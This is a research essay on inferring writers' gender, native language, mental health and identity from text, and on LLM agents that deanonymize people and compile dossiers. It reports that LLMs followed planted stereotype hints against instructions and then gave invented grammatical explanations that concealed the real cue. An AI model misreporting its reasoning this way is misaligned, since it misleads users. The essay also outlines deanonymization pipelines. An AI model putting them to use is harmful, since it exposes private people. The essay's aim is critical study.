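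The comparison makes the list look somewhat better than it is. The list describes the person rather than the sample, so it barely changes when the text comes from another forum. Many of the 141 forums are also about particular countries, and the researchers inferred each person's native language from the country shown beside their username. A Pole who lives in Sweden may display a Swedish flag and post in Swedish forums, in which case both the list and the label will wrongly indicate Swedish. That probably doesn't happen often. In a thread that invited people to write in their native language, 84% of the users the researchers could check wrote in the expected one, and the researchers attribute many of the mismatches to their language-detection software.

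Suppose that 80% of posters in a knitting forum are women. A program that answers "woman" whenever someone writes about yarn would be right 80% of the time there, which is better than most results for single posts in this field, but it would be wrong about every man in the forum. In a knitting forum with equal numbers of men and women, the same program would be right only half the time.

The odds formula shows why a man in the first forum is hard to classify correctly. The odds start at 4:1 that a poster is a woman. If his posts contain a cue that is twice as common among men, the odds fall to 2:1, and the best guess is still "woman". The guess changes only if his cues are together more than four times as common among men as among women. Writing more about knitting doesn't help him, because his fiftieth post about yarn adds no evidence about his sex beyond what the first provided.

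So topic is legitimate evidence, but how well it predicts sex depends on the forum. An advertiser who sells wool in the first forum can use the 80% figure and accept the errors. The advertiser could even use topic in the second forum after checking the proportions there instead of relying on the old ones. But nobody can claim that the program detects a person's sex from their writing. The program also misclassifies the same 20% of people every time because of their hobby, so its errors are not random.

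### People who do not write like the average

Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, studied people whose word use is more typical of the other gender. They collected 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 American Twitter users and inferred each person's gender from their first name, using official records of how many men and women have that name. A classifier that counted the 10,000 most common words was right for 88% of them, compared with 56% for always answering "man".

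They then balanced the numbers of men and women and grouped people by the words they used, without giving the software anyone's gender. Most of the groups were still lopsided. One group of 1,345 people, whose typical words include "blogged", "giveaway", "recipe" and "fabric", was 90% women. Another, with words like "api" and "developer", was 85% men.

These groups are real versions of the knitting forum. Guessing that everyone in a group has the majority gender would be right for about three-quarters of the people in the 17 groups the paper describes, but wrong for all of the roughly 140 men in the group that tweeted about recipes and fabric. Altogether, Bamman and colleagues counted 1,242 men in mostly female groups and 1,052 women in mostly male ones.

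Some groups also reversed the overall gender differences. Women on average used fewer dictionary words than men, but the recipe-and-fabric group used more than men did. Men on average swore more than women, but four of the mostly male groups, including the software developers, swore less than the average woman.

Average differences between men and women can reflect topic even when they look like differences in style. Men mentioned names of people, companies and teams about 30% more often than women, which earlier researchers might have attributed to a more "informative" male style. But women in the groups devoted to sports, politics and technology used names about as often as the men in those groups, and more often than men overall. Anyone who writes about basketball has to name players. Bamman and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study of blogs by Herring and Paolillo, in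 which apparent style differences between men and women disappeared when the researchers compared diaries with diaries and link collections with link collections.

People whose language the classifier rated less typical of their gender also tended to have a smaller share of that gender among the people they talked to on Twitter. On average, 58% of the people women talked to were women. The share was 77% for the tenth of women whose language was rated most typically female and 40% for the tenth rated least so. Men showed the same pattern. They may adapt to the people they talk to, or choose people who share their interests, and the data can't show which. In either case, collecting more tweets would not necessarily correct the classifier's mistakes about people whose language is atypical of their gender.

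Bamman and colleagues also doubt that anyone can fully separate style from topic. "Basketball", "bball" and "hoops" all refer to the same sport, but choosing "hoops" is a matter of style. Masking all three words therefore removes some information about style along with the topic, so the style-only scores are best treated as rough estimates. The comparison between familiar and unfamiliar forums doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't require sorting words into style and topic.

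### Which cue did the language model use?

LLMs have no list of word weights that a person can inspect, and the reasons they give for their answers may be false. *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* tested those reasons by editing the texts. The researchers took 440 learners' essays by speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish. They added a false signature to some, with a name and address from another of the four countries, and a stereotyped remark to others, such as one about drinking espresso at the bar and never having a cappuccino in the afternoon. They told the models to ignore such hints and judge only the language.

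The table gives F1 scores for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For the second column, software removed the names of people, places and organizations from the essays. For the third, three LLM agents separately listed each essay's oddities of grammar, vocabulary and idiom, and a fourth named the language from their notes without seeing the essay.

| Essay | One prompt | One prompt, names removed | Several agents |
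|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 96.5 | 96.4 | 73.7 |
| With a misleading signature | 24.6 | 95.6 | 73.2 |
| With a misleading stereotype | 31.0 | 28.3 | 73.1 |

A single sentence about coffee overturned most of the model's correct answers. A model that always followed the false hint would score zero, so a score of 25 or 31 means the model sometimes did not follow it, though such a score may be close to what random guessing among four languages would produce. Removing names eliminated the clues in signatures but not topical clues such as mentions of espresso.

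The models did not mention the added lines in their explanations. They cited features of the writer's English, and sometimes made up grammatical rules to justify an answer that the hint in those lines had evidently caused. Anyone who read only the explanation would have thought that the model had followed its instructions.

The researchers also argue that LLMs owe their near-perfect scores on ordinary essays to superficial clues, but their results don't quite establish this. Removing the names from unedited essays lowered the score by only 0.1, so the model didn't need them. It may have used other cultural references, such as the *Abitur* (the German school-leaving exam), or the learners' mistakes. The experiment does show that the model will follow a false clue, which is enough to make its output unsafe as evidence in court.

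The agents' score of about 73 is probably closer to what style alone can support, though it may be too low because an essay with few mistakes gives the final agent little evidence.

Stereotypes affect guesses about other attributes too. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 LLMs on 150 invented people, divided equally into those who fitted stereotypes, those who defied them and those who were neutral. The over-inference rates were 44.8%, 37.0% and 43.9% respectively, and all 12 models over-inferred more about people who fitted stereotypes than about those who defied them. This may seem surprising, since a stereotype is more likely to be false of someone who defies it. Perhaps details that contradict a stereotype make the models more cautious. Stereotyping explains only part of the problem, because the rate for neutral people was almost as high as for stereotypical ones, and most of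 the over-inference in all three groups was fabrication.

A much smaller test used real writers. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six LLMs three students' handwritten answers to an exam question about whether they were happy. The models had to match the answers to a man of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The 17-year-old wrote formally and said that he was content but unsure whether he was happy. The 45-year-old wrote about season tickets for ice hockey. In a separate test, the models had to estimate the writers' ages without being told the three options.

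| Model | Matches right | Average stated confidence | Estimates of the 17-year-old's age that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

Random matching would be right a third of the time. The three weakest models usually attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman, apparently because they associated formal, hesitant writing with maturity.

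These figures don't measure how often LLMs misjudge people's ages. Lee used only three texts, all chosen because they go against the stereotype, and formal writing may well be a sign of older age on average. Lee also didn't compare the models with human readers, who might have made the same mistake, and nobody can now check the recorded ages against the signed originals, which are missing. But the test does show that several models repeatedly misjudge a person who doesn't fit the stereotype, and do so with high confidence.

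Small changes to the prompt had large effects on some models. Saying that the answers came from a community-college biology exam reduced Claude's accuracy from 94% to 69%, although the answers were the same. Reminding the models that people may write differently for different audiences, as a student does for a teacher, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. The reminder made no detectable difference to the three weakest models.

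After most of the matching tests, Lee revealed the right answers and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 used the word "stereotype" or a variant of it in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and often applied it to its own reasoning. It was also the least accurate and most confident of the six. The number of mistakes doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4o made nearly as many and used the word in only two of 114 explanations. Each conversation was separate, so DeepSeek couldn't learn from its earlier answers. But a user who read one of its apologies might easily conclude that it was the model least likely to stereotype.

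## Mental health predictions and how their labels were made

Topic is an even bigger problem when the attribute is a mental illness. Researchers can rarely examine the people whose posts they study, so they usually look for people who mention a diagnosis or post in a forum about the illness. Both methods select people who write about the condition, so a model can score well by recognizing the topic.

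Researchers mainly use four kinds of evidence to decide who has a condition.

| Source of the label | Who counts as having the condition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Anyone who posts something like "I was diagnosed with depression" | Nobody checks the claim, and people who keep quiet may count as healthy |
| Support forum | Anyone who posts in a forum about the condition or follows a charity for it | Relatives and professionals count as patients |
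| Questionnaire | Anyone who scores above a cut-off on a standard set of questions | It measures recent symptoms, which can have other causes |
| Medical record or clinical interview | Anyone whom a clinician has diagnosed | It misses people who never sought help, and few patients share both their records and their posts |

Depression labels are rarely based on medical evidence. In 2018, Eichstaedt and colleagues used Facebook posts to predict depression recorded in medical files. But in *AI in the Wild*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that only 7.4% of 67 depression studies published between 2022 and 2025 used clinical labels. Another 10.3% used questionnaires, and 5.9% used public statements. In the remaining 76.5%, the labels came from annotating the text or from forum tags, so they mostly reflect whether a post sounds depressed.

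Such labels are easier to predict. On average, predictions correlated with the labels at 0.75 for classifying single posts as depressed or not, 0.53 for classifying people, and 0.25 for estimating how severe a person's depression was. About 79% of the studies worked with single posts.

### How a label turns into a shortcut

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, copied the labelling methods of earlier studies to see how well they work for schizophrenia. This is how they built a dataset from public statements:

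1. They searched Twitter for phrases in which people report a diagnosis of schizophrenia, removed irrelevant matches by hand, and collected the tweets of the 412 people who remained.
2. They took a random sample of other Twitter users and discarded anyone whose posts mentioned schizophrenia.
3. They matched the two groups on how much they tweeted and how many followers they had.
4. They trained a classifier to tell the groups apart by their words.

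Discarding people who mention schizophrenia keeps some undeclared patients out of the comparison group, but it also means that everyone in the patient group has discussed schizophrenia in public and nobody in the comparison group has. A patient's sister or a psychiatrist who mentions schizophrenia is excluded, so the classifier isn't trained to distinguish people like them from patients. Some researchers delete the post that announces the diagnosis, but the same person has probably also written about medication, therapists or stigma.

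Labeling people by the forums they use more directly includes people who don't have the condition. *MATCHA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied forums about seven conditions on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and used an LLM to find users who had posted explicit evidence, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. Only 8.9% of users in the autism forums had done so. The highest share was 28.6%, in the forums for generalized anxiety disorder. Many of the others may have the condition without saying so.

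Even the explicit evidence is sometimes about someone other than the writer. For autism and ADHD, the researchers accepted reports by family members, so a mother who writes about her son's autism diagnosis is in the autism group. People in these two groups used "she" and "he" more often than the comparison group did, as one would expect of parents. Jin and colleagues say clearly that their labels are not diagnoses, but a model trained on the autism group could easily learn to recognize parents.

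### Public signals tested on confirmed patients

Ernala and colleagues could test for the shortcut because they also had posts by people whose diagnosis was certain. They recruited 88 patients with schizophrenia and 55 healthy people, who all shared their Facebook or Twitter archives, and set aside 20 patients and nine healthy people for testing.

They then trained four classifiers on word counts, including LIWC categories. The first used people who had announced a diagnosis. The second used only those whose announcements two psychiatrists judged genuine after reading the surrounding tweets. The third used followers of a schizophrenia support organization and, like an earlier study, counted them all as patients. The fourth used the remaining confirmed patients.

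| Training group | People with the label | AUC on similar data | AUC on the 29 test people | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of the organization | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| People who announced a diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Announcements judged genuine | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Confirmed patients | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

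The classifier that scored best on its own data did worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20 is far below chance, so it usually gave healthy people higher scores than patients. The word weights make the reason fairly clear. "Mental health", "stigma", "help" and "thanks" raised the score, while "I'm" and swear words lowered it, a pattern that fits a campaigner or a charity worker. The classifier therefore labelled a patient who swore a lot as healthy and a healthy person who joked about being "mentally ill" as a patient.

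Having psychiatrists check the announcements improved the classifier, but only to the level of chance. Its F1 of 0.70 is misleading because it flagged 23 of the 29 people. Flagging all of them would have scored 0.82, slightly more than even the classifier trained on patients.

The label is probably not the only cause of the failure. The three public datasets came from Twitter, whereas 99% of the posts by patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues argue that the language on the two platforms was equivalent, citing similarity scores of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy people. But when they compared the organization's followers with the patients, they treated a score of 0.91 on a similar measure as a sign of how different those groups are. The classifier trained on patients also had an advantage, since the same project recruited both those patients and the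 people it was tested on. With only 29 people in the test, the exact figures are uncertain, though a fall from 0.95 to 0.20 is too large to be due to chance.

### Moving between depression datasets

In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) found the same weakness in depression classifiers. Accuracy fell substantially when they trained a classifier on one platform and tested it on another. They also identified several confounds that can make researchers overestimate how well such classifiers work.

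A model can do worse on a new dataset even when the platform stays the same. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) used three datasets, all from Reddit. In TRT, the depressed users are members of r/depression and the others come from r/AskReddit. In eRisk and RSDD, the depressed users had reported a diagnosis. RSDD also leaves out all posts in mental health forums, as does SMHD, a dataset on several conditions that Cohan and colleagues published in 2018. The table shows F1 for depressed users, with the AUC in brackets, for the language model BERT.

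| Trained on | Tested on TRT | Tested on eRisk | Tested on RSDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | 0.82 (0.98) | 0.15 (0.84) | 0.22 (0.66) |
| eRisk | 0.50 (0.83) | 0.71 (0.95) | 0.36 (0.81) |
| RSDD | 0.47 (0.82) | 0.44 (0.84) | 0.53 (0.86) |

The model trained on TRT did extremely well on TRT and badly elsewhere. On eRisk, its F1 was 0.15. Labelling everyone as depressed would have given about 0.22, because about one person in eight in eRisk has the depression label. The model still ranked people in eRisk fairly well, with an AUC of 0.84, so a better cut-off would fix much of this failure. A new cut-off would help much less on RSDD, where the ranking was poor.

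Removing the mental health forums from RSDD seems to have made the scores more realistic. BERT scored lower when trained and tested on RSDD than when trained and tested on any of the other datasets, but its score dropped the least when the RSDD-trained model was tested on other data. It's less clear that the removal produced a better model. On TRT, the model trained on RSDD scored 0.47 and the one trained on eRisk scored 0.50, although RSDD has about 9,000 depressed users and eRisk has 214.

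Newer models still have this problem. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* reports an F1 of 0.918 for MentalBERT, a BERT model trained on mental health text, but also a consistent drop in performance when researchers tested models across platforms. Hasan and Saquer (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, present four datasets on which models also reach high F1 scores, about 93% to 99%.

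### Looking for symptoms

Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix the problem by limiting what the model can use. They based their method on the PHQ-9, a nine-question form that doctors use to screen for depression. Nine small classifiers each score every post for one symptom, such as poor sleep or loss of interest. A second model receives only these scores, not the words of the posts, so it can't use a forum's favourite subjects to predict whether the writer is depressed.

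They also tested a much simpler method, which counts hand-written phrases such as "can't sleep", and a looser one, which adds a tenth score that can capture any useful signal. The averages below are calculated from their F1 scores.

| Method | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Counting symptom phrases | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Nine symptom scores | 0.55 | 0.43 |
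| Nine symptom scores and one free score | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| BERT without restrictions | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The repair improves transfer from 0.36 to 0.43, but a list of phrases achieves about half of that gain without a neural network. The free score added 0.14 on familiar data and slightly reduced accuracy on new data, as one would expect of a shortcut.

The symptom classifiers can misclassify "I completely lost my interest in him" as the loss of interest that accompanies depression. Most of their training data came from mental health forums, and their average F1 fell by almost 0.23 when the researchers left those posts out.

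*Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a questionnaire to choose which posts to give a model. For each user, it picks the 16 posts most similar to a set of template sentences, such as "I always cry". Its F1 on eRisk data was 70.3, compared with 63 for the best competing method. However, the templates also include "I am diagnosed with depression" and "I am treating my depression", so part of the method is a search for explicit disclosures.

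People also post about other people's symptoms, which makes labelling harder. In *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, Manduru and Domeniconi (2026) told an LLM to extract only first-person evidence of symptoms, but the LLM still made mistakes. It took "they get really violent" as a sign of agitation in the writer, who worked at a mental health clinic and was describing the children there. It also treated someone's admission that they didn't know much about tax as evidence of worthlessness. The researchers therefore added a step in which the LLM checks whether the evidence is about the writer.

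Their method was better at finding relevant posts than earlier ones, but its precision was only 0.17, so about five out of six posts it kept were not ones that annotators had marked as showing symptoms. In their main test, they left a question unanswered when a person had posted nothing relevant to it, whereas earlier systems treated a lack of relevant posts as a sign of health. That is a sensible change, but all their tests used Reddit data from the eRisk series, so the results show little about how well the method would work on other data.

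### Posts from before the diagnosis

Another fix is to train only on what people wrote before their diagnosis, when they had less reason to discuss it. Liu, Biester and Mihalcea (2023), in *Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data*, did this for depression and tested the classifiers on people whose labels came from a survey. Many types of classifier improved. The result is better evidence than most because the test labels did not depend on anyone's public statements.

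People often discuss a condition before they announce it. In *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 739 Reddit users who had each disclosed one of eight conditions. After removing the disclosures, they searched 89,605 other posts for language about the difficulties typical of each user's condition. Over the year before disclosure, this language was most common in the final month for six conditions, and the search for a clinical explanation was the theme that grew most for five. Even with the disclosures removed, a model trained on these earlier posts could learn to recognize people who are reading about a diagnosis.

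The rise before disclosure is uncertain. Ma and colleagues compared the same people's posts from the final month before disclosure and from at least six months before it, and found no statistically significant difference for any condition. The language did not fade after disclosure, and for four conditions it peaked then. The study's word lists also missed much of what human coders noticed.

The sample is also unusual because the researchers dropped 977 of the 1,881 shortlisted users for mentioning more than one of the eight conditions in their disclosure. This keeps the groups distinct, but it leaves out many people who have, say, both depression and anxiety. People may also disclose a diagnosis years after receiving it.

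### Keeping authors apart

Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, tried to stop the model from recognizing individual authors by putting each author's posts in either the training or the test data, never both. The data were 286,994 Reddit posts, half from forums such as r/Anxiety and half from general forums such as r/AskReddit. A simple classifier with 13 features reached an F1 of 89% and an AUC of 0.95.

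Separating authors is good practice, but it's hard to see how anyone could confirm the separation for the half of the posts that came from general forums, because those posts had no consistent user identifiers. More importantly, separating authors doesn't remove the effect of topic, since every post labeled "anxiety" still comes from a forum about anxiety.

Utsa also masked words such as "anxiety" and "panic", which appeared in 71.9% of the anxiety posts and 0.7% of the others. F1 fell by less than one point, but masking could have only an indirect effect because none of the 13 features counts those words. The features measure sentiment, the use of "I" and "my", and simple properties such as length.

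The pronoun features alone gave an F1 of 87%. Utsa interprets this as a sign of the self-focused attention that psychologists associate with anxiety. The purposes of the forums could also explain it, because people go to r/Anxiety to describe their own problems and to r/AskReddit to ask others questions. Someone asking for help with a broken boiler would also write "I" a lot. Comparing r/Anxiety with forums where people describe other personal problems would show which explanation is right.

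Utsa also looked for the same patterns outside Reddit, in interviews with 35 people. The abstract describes them as having diagnosed anxiety disorders, but the study divided them by their scores on a depression questionnaire. Nine of 12 features gave results consistent with those from Reddit. If that means the differences ran in the same direction, 12 coin tosses would give at least nine heads about 7% of the time. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that the patterns are a general sign of distress, and they don't test whether the patterns indicate anxiety in particular.

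### Flagging a general population

Of Ernala and colleagues' classifiers, the one trained on patients did best, so it is a fair one to judge screening by. It flagged 14 of 20 patients (70%) and one of nine healthy people (11%). Suppose someone used it to screen 10,000 adults, of whom one in 200 has schizophrenia.

It would flag 35 of the 50 people with schizophrenia and about 1,106 of the 9,950 without it, so about 97% of the people it flagged would not have the condition.

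One false alarm among nine people gives only a very rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 48%. For at least half of the flags to be right, the rate would have to be at most 0.35%, near the bottom of that range. Showing that it was this low would require testing about 850 people without schizophrenia and getting no false alarms. The nine had also passed a psychiatric screening, whereas a general population includes many people with depression or bipolar disorder, who are probably harder to tell from patients with schizophrenia.

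### Whether to screen anyway

Software that screens social-media posts might find people who need help but don't get it. More than half of those with anxiety disorders never receive a diagnosis, according to Utsa, and many people write about their symptoms before they see a doctor. Other users may not notice these symptoms. Ma and colleagues tested 360 correlations between what people wrote and the votes and comments they received, and only nine were statistically significant. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, a review of 75 studies, also predicts great benefits for monitoring and diagnosis, but it found no standard way to check whether such studies are valid.

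Flags would also be right much more often in a clinic. If half of the people referred to a specialist had schizophrenia, 86% of the flags would be right at the same error rates. Nguyen and colleagues imagine clinicians using such software to follow patients' symptoms, and their method shows which posts led to a prediction so the clinician can read them. This use seems reasonable if the patient consents. Even outside a clinic, a wrong flag does little harm if it only produces a link to a helpline.

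But a flag is more serious when it leads to a call from a doctor or the police, especially with more than 30 false alarms for every true one. Suspected psychosis carries a stigma, and the people flagged have usually not agreed to an examination. People who know that software is analyzing a support forum may also stop writing honestly there, which would harm its members and make the predictions less accurate.

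Screening also has the most to offer people who have not told anyone they are ill. They are much harder to find than people who tweet about a diagnosis they already have, and public statements are a poor way to learn about them. One of Ernala and colleagues' patients posted mainly about travel and hobbies, and the classifier trained on genuine announcements labelled that person healthy.

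## From inferred attributes to named people

A correct guess about a writer's age or job only places them in a large group. Several correct guesses together can narrow that group to one named person.

Suppose a pseudonymous account seems to belong to a nurse in her thirties who was born in Norway and lives in a city of two million. The shares below are invented, and the figures in the last column are calculated as if the attributes were unrelated.

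| Attribute added | Share of people who have it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | | 2,000,000 |
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 1,000,000 |
| In her thirties | 15% | 150,000 |
| Nurse | 2% | 3,000 |
| Born in Norway | 1 in 2,000 | 1.5 |

None of these attributes is unusual except the last, and 1,000 people in the city share even that one.

The count changes when attributes are correlated. If nine out of ten nurses are women, learning that a nurse is a woman rules out few people. The share of nurses among women is then 3.6%, not 2%, and the final count is 2.7. For a man with the same job, age and birthplace, the count is 0.3, so if such a man exists, he is probably the only one. People who don't fit the usual pattern are harder to classify correctly, but much easier to single out once they have been.

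Wrong guesses do more damage because any one of them removes the real writer from the list. On Staab and colleagues' Reddit profiles, GPT-4 was 72% to 98% accurate on each of these five attributes. If the errors were independent, all five guesses would be right only 44% of the time. In the other cases, the list might still contain one or two people, with no sign that they were the wrong ones. A careful searcher would therefore rank people instead of ruling them out. Ignoring the guess about age, for example, lengthens the list from about three women to 18, which is still short enough to check.

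Exact facts reduce the number of possible people much faster. Latanya Sweeney calculated that the combination of zip code, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of the US population. A typical zip code has roughly 8,000 residents, but 80 years of birth dates and two genders make about 58,000 combinations, so most residents share theirs with no one else in the zip code. Few posts reveal a birth date, but a long posting history can reveal far more than three attributes.

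### An agent that looks for the name

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify people by name from their posts. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn page. An LLM summarized each user's posts, removing direct identifiers such as the user's name, username and web addresses but keeping institutions, interests, demographic details and colleagues' names. An agent, meaning an LLM that can search the web and decide its own next steps, then tried to identify each person.

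The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, a precision of 90%. It abstained on almost all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

It did worse on Reddit. Among 25 academics whose usernames contained their real names, which the researchers had removed, it identified 13 and misidentified five. Among 36 people who had asked for advice on their résumés, it identified nine and misidentified one. The researchers suggest that many of these people wrote about software jobs in general terms, without mentioning an employer or a project.

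Only one of the tests involved people whose names the researchers did not already know. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and proposed 11 names. The researchers judged nine of these names correct by comparing transcripts with academic profiles, but no scientist confirmed a match.

### Matching accounts in bulk

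The agent's success depends partly on the search engine it uses, so Lermen and colleagues also built a more controlled test. It started with 987 LinkedIn profiles, and the task was to find each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The method has four stages:

1. Extract: an LLM turns each person's text into a summary of details that could help identify them.
2. Search: software converts the summaries into embeddings and finds the accounts most similar to each LinkedIn profile.
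3. Reason: an LLM compares the profile with this shortlist and picks the likeliest match, or none.
4. Calibrate: each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the researchers discard those below a cut-off.

The table shows recall, here the share of the 987 people whose account the method found, at two levels of precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
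| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then careful reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The classical method is an adaptation of one that Narayanan and Shmatikov used in 2008 to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It compares people on 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and gives rare ones more weight. It was not a strong competitor here. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its scores could not separate those cases from its mistakes. The more informative comparison is between 4.4% and 45.1%, since it shows how much the LLM adds by reading the shortlist. (Elsewhere the paper gives 33.0% for what appears to be the same test, so the exact figure is uncertain. The conclusion would be the same.)

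A larger pool of candidates makes the task harder, but only gradually. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The researchers extrapolate to 45% with a million, which is plausible but untested.

The results were far worse when the method had only people's tastes to go on. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in r/movies and in smaller film forums, and treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts. The method used only which films people discussed, when they discussed them, and what they thought of them. At 99% precision, it linked 2.8% of the accounts. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had excluded everyone who did not mention at least one film in both places.

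Recall rose with the number of films in common, from 1.2% for people with one to 17.0% for those with ten or more.

In another Reddit test, the method could use everything people wrote, including their cities, jobs and hobbies. The researchers took 5,000 users with at least 200 comments each and split each user's history into two parts at least a year apart. The method correctly linked the two parts for about a third of the users, at 99% precision. Two parts of one account are probably more alike than a person's main and secret accounts, so the method would likely link a smaller share of secret accounts.

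Much of the success on Hacker News therefore came from career facts, many of which users had stated outright. The film test is closer to pure inference from indirect cues, and its result is about a sixteenth of the Hacker News result.

### Would it work on people who hide?

People who link to their LinkedIn page may mention their employer or home town more freely than people who are trying to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may therefore be too high for ordinary accounts. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about an average profile. If they are right, the method would mostly abstain on cautious users, and the names it did produce would still usually be correct.

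The argument is reasonable at strict cut-offs but fails at looser ones, because precision depends on the number of right answers as well as wrong ones. The agent gave a wrong name for 25 of 338 people, or 7.4%. If it were run on 1,000 users who were more cautious, identified only 5% of them, and guessed wrong at the same rate, it would name 50 people correctly and 74 incorrectly, for a precision of 40%. The matching method, at 99% precision, guessed wrong for fewer than one person in 200. If its recall also fell to 5%, it would produce 50 right names and about five wrong ones, so more than 90% would still be right.

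Many accounts also have no counterpart. Someone searching Hacker News for a particular person's secret account will often be looking for one that doesn't exist, in which case any match is false. The researchers added 5,000 Reddit users with no true match to measure how often such false matches occur. They conclude that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the method could find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

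A test on 5,000 people is far too small to support that claim. Out of ten million accounts, 1,000 would have a match and the method would find 90 of them. To keep 90% precision, it could wrongly match only ten of the others, or about one in a million. Even if it made no mistakes about the 5,000 test users, the true rate of false matches could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000. That would mean about 6,000 false matches alongside the 90 true ones, and a precision of 1.5%. The claim may be correct, but it rests on too few people, as does the schizophrenia classifier's false-alarm rate, which came from nine healthy people.

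### Starting from the name

Finding facts about a known person is a different and usually easier task. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that starts with a name and enough information to rule out namesakes, then writes a dossier from sources anyone can query online. The details here come partly from two press reports: Antipov (2026), *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, on a Russian security news site, and *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

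About 140 volunteers agreed to let the agent investigate them, and 89 read their dossier in full and answered questions about it. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Participants rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce the same dossier, though most had presumably never tried to compile one. About 80% saw at least one fact they thought extremely hard to find, and 27% rated the potential harm from disclosure as high.

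The agent worked out that one volunteer's two relationships had overlapped, which exposed an affair the volunteer had thought well hidden. It also found a relative in a psychiatric institution and connected anonymous accounts to their owners.

Many of these discoveries involved little or no inference from writing. The agent searched social networks, public registers and commercial databases, including services that look up data from past leaks. If a relative has posted about someone's stay in hospital, the agent only has to find the post. Discovering the affair required more inference, because the agent had to combine two sets of dates. It also inferred time zones from when people had saved changes to their code. One volunteer was sure that their home address appeared nowhere online and that the agent must have deduced it, but the agent could also have found it in a database the volunteer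 didn't know about.

The accuracy ratings combine facts the agent found with facts it inferred, so they don't measure how well it infers. They do show that writing carefully gives a person little protection, because a cousin may mention the family even if that person never does.

Nearly 97% of participants found at least one mistake in their dossiers, although a detailed check of 20 dossiers found only about 3% of claims to be false and another 2% impossible to settle. The two results are compatible because the dossiers are so long. At an error rate of 3%, a text with 115 independent claims has only a 3% chance of containing no errors. Most of the errors were minor, but according to 爱范儿, 13% of the assessed false statements could have caused serious harm. In one dossier, the agent wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements. In another, it mistook a family cat with a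 Facebook page for the participant's sister.

One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false details online, including a changed birth year and an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper. The agent noted in its dossier that the person seemed to be covering their tracks. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, raising the cost of the investigation by about 5%.

### Cheaper or better?

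To compare the agent with professionals, Paleka and colleagues hired three private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent had to answer 88 questions about the families, relationships and homes of seven volunteers. The investigators could use their usual paid databases and AI tools.

| | Questions answered correctly | Average cost per investigation |
|---|---|---|
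| Investigators, after about four hours | 55% | $284 |
| Agent, small budget | 55% | $16 |
| Agent, larger budget | 78% | $70 |

Both research papers argue that AI has lowered the cost of such investigations more than it has expanded what is possible. Three people worked on both papers, so their agreement is not independent. Few people would pay $284 to investigate an ordinary person, but a jealous colleague, or a fraudster who expects to make $50 from each victim, may well pay $16.

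The equal scores at an eighteenth of the price support the argument. The last row of the table fits it less well, since the agent answered many more questions than the investigators at a quarter of their cost. According to Antipov, it answered 15 that none of them had. This could mean that the agent is better at the work, or only that four hours was too short. The investigators also could not interview witnesses or visit places, which they would normally do. With seven subjects and three investigators, the study is too small to settle the question, but it gives no reason to think that ability has stayed the same.

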